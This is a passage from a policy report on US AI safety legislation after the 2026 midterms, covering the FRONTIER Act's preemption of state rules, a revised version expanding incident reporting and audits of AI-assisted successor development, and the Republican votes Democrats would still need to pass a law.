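As introduced in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits, independent verification or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. If it passed in that form before 2028, it might displace SB 813 before any organisation had assessed a model under it.

### A new majority

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority, in the midterms on 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats then elected Lieu as caucus chair, their party's fourth-highest post in the chamber. He wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress met in January, but a scandal over Nvidia and China had made chip export controls a higher priority for the remaining weeks.

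The FRONTIER Act began to change again after the election. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

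The additions match the year's two main worries. More incident reporting is an obvious response to the Hugging Face incident, and rules on self-improving AI address the danger that Coxon described. But Trahan also had a new reason to write a stronger bill, because her party would soon control the House and would need fewer Republican votes. A change to the text in August, before Coxon resigned and before the election, would have been much stronger evidence that the incident had changed her mind.

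Democrats will still need Republican support to pass a law. Under the Senate's usual rules, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The new caucus had seven House Republicans when it launched.

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, it may be because voters elected new members rather than because the evidence persuaded existing ones. Wiener won a House seat in November and has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification. His vote for a federal bill would add support in Congress without reflecting a change of mind, since he had already written SB 1047 and SB 53.
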